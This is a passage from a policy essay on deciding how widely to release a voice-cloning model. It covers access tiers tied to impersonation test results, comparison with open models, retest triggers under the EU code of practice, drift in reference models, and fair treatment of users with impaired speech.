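The results can then determine how widely a developer releases the model. A developer would start with the most restricted level and move to a wider one only after meeting its conditions:

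| Access | Results that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Preset voices | The service stays in the approved voices even when testers try to make it leave them |
| Vetted customers | Copies often pass and the automatic safeguards are too weak for the public, but staff can confirm each customer's purpose and the target's consent |
| General access with consent checks | The expected number of successful impersonations a month stays below a limit fixed in advance, even at the high end of the estimate |
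| Open weights | With all removable safeguards off, copies pass no more often than those from the best open model, and the new model doesn't make impersonation noticeably easier in other ways |

Suppose the developer had set a limit of 100 successful impersonations a month for general access. The service with 850 would exceed it, so it would stay restricted to vetted customers. If its copies remained equally convincing, its consent check could let through no more than 0.24% of attempts for the service to meet the limit. The developer would need about 1,270 independent trials without a failure to show this.

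Publishing the weights would remove the consent check. If the same 50,000 attempts used the downloaded model, 42,500 would succeed. But if the best existing open model already passed 80% of the time, 40,000 of those attempts would have succeeded anyway, and the release would add 2,500. This assumes the number of attempts stays the same, but a model that runs in a phone's browser might add far more successes by attracting people who could never have installed the older one. The condition for open weights therefore covers ease of use as well as likeness.

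The comparison also has to allow for chance. If the developer tests each model on a separate sample of 300 targets, a difference between 80% and 85% is within the margin of error. Using the same targets for both models usually narrows the margin. If the margin is still too wide to show which model is better, the developer should test more targets before publishing a model that can't be withdrawn.

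Results go out of date, so the developer should also say in advance what will trigger a new test. The EU code asks companies to update their assessments after material changes to a model or its use, after serious incidents, and when better evaluation methods appear. For voice cloning, the triggers could be:

- A new version copies voices better, needs less audio, or adds a language or live conversation.
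- The company changes a safeguard or connects the model to another tool, such as one that makes phone calls.
- Someone finds a reliable way around a check, or reports of fraud rise sharply.
- A new open model overtakes the one used for comparison.
- Attempts at misuse rise well above the number assumed in the original decision.

The code also requires a new report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. Six months would also be a sensible interval for retesting a hosted voice service. Developers who publish a model's weights can't recall them after a retest, so their original test should cover foreseeable changes, such as fine-tuning by users.

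### Objections

Critics could fairly call any cut-off arbitrary, because a service with 99 successful impersonations a month is not meaningfully safer than one with 101. AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, argues for tying risk levels to expected harm, which is best practice in nuclear safety and aviation (AIGI, 2025). Where that isn't possible, it recommends a systematic qualitative assessment.

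For voice cloning, the number of successful impersonations only partly measures expected harm. A better estimate would also require knowing how often an accepted voice leads to a payment and how much the victim loses, and nobody has published reliable figures for either. The limit will therefore remain partly a judgement about how much harm to accept in return for a useful service.

Even a somewhat arbitrary limit is better than none if the developer has to set it early. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes this point about the code, which requires companies to decide in advance what would be unacceptable instead of using their discretion near release. A company that has already built a product and announced a launch date will be tempted to find its results acceptable.

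The comparison with open models has a more serious weakness, which is that it could let pass rates rise across all developers. If each new model's pass rate could be 2 points higher than the previous best, ten releases could raise it by 20 points, though no single increase would look important. The EU code deals with a similar problem by limiting which models can serve as a "safe reference". Such a model must have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published. If it loses that status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

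Voice developers could guard against drift by keeping one fixed model and one set of recordings as a permanent reference. They would report how a new model compares with both that reference and the current best model. If the new model was far better than the reference but no better than its rivals, refusing to release it would prevent little fraud. An independent review would be more useful, because it could warn banks and the public how far the whole field had advanced.

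Detectors also become less reliable as speech generators and phone software change. Kato expects that detectors would need to be evaluated on, and possibly adapted to, the particular generators and channels they will face. A good detection result should therefore never be the only reason for wider access. Before releasing open weights, a developer can ask whether release would still be right if detectors caught no imitations. If not, the case for release depends on a protection that may not last.

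Strict consent checks can also exclude disabled users, and an average refusal rate can hide this. Suppose that 100,000 honest customers apply, of whom 500 have impaired speech. The check refuses 60% of those with impaired speech, or 300 people, and 0.5% of the others, or about 500. The overall refusal rate is only 0.8%, even though the check refuses most of the customers with impaired speech, who may need the service more than anyone else.

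Developers should therefore recruit disabled users for the test and report separately how often they are refused. If staff check these customers without a live reading, the test should cover that route too and hold it to the same limit on impostors. A small company that can't afford such checks could still offer cloning through hospitals or speech therapists who already know the patients, even if it isn't ready to open the service to the public.
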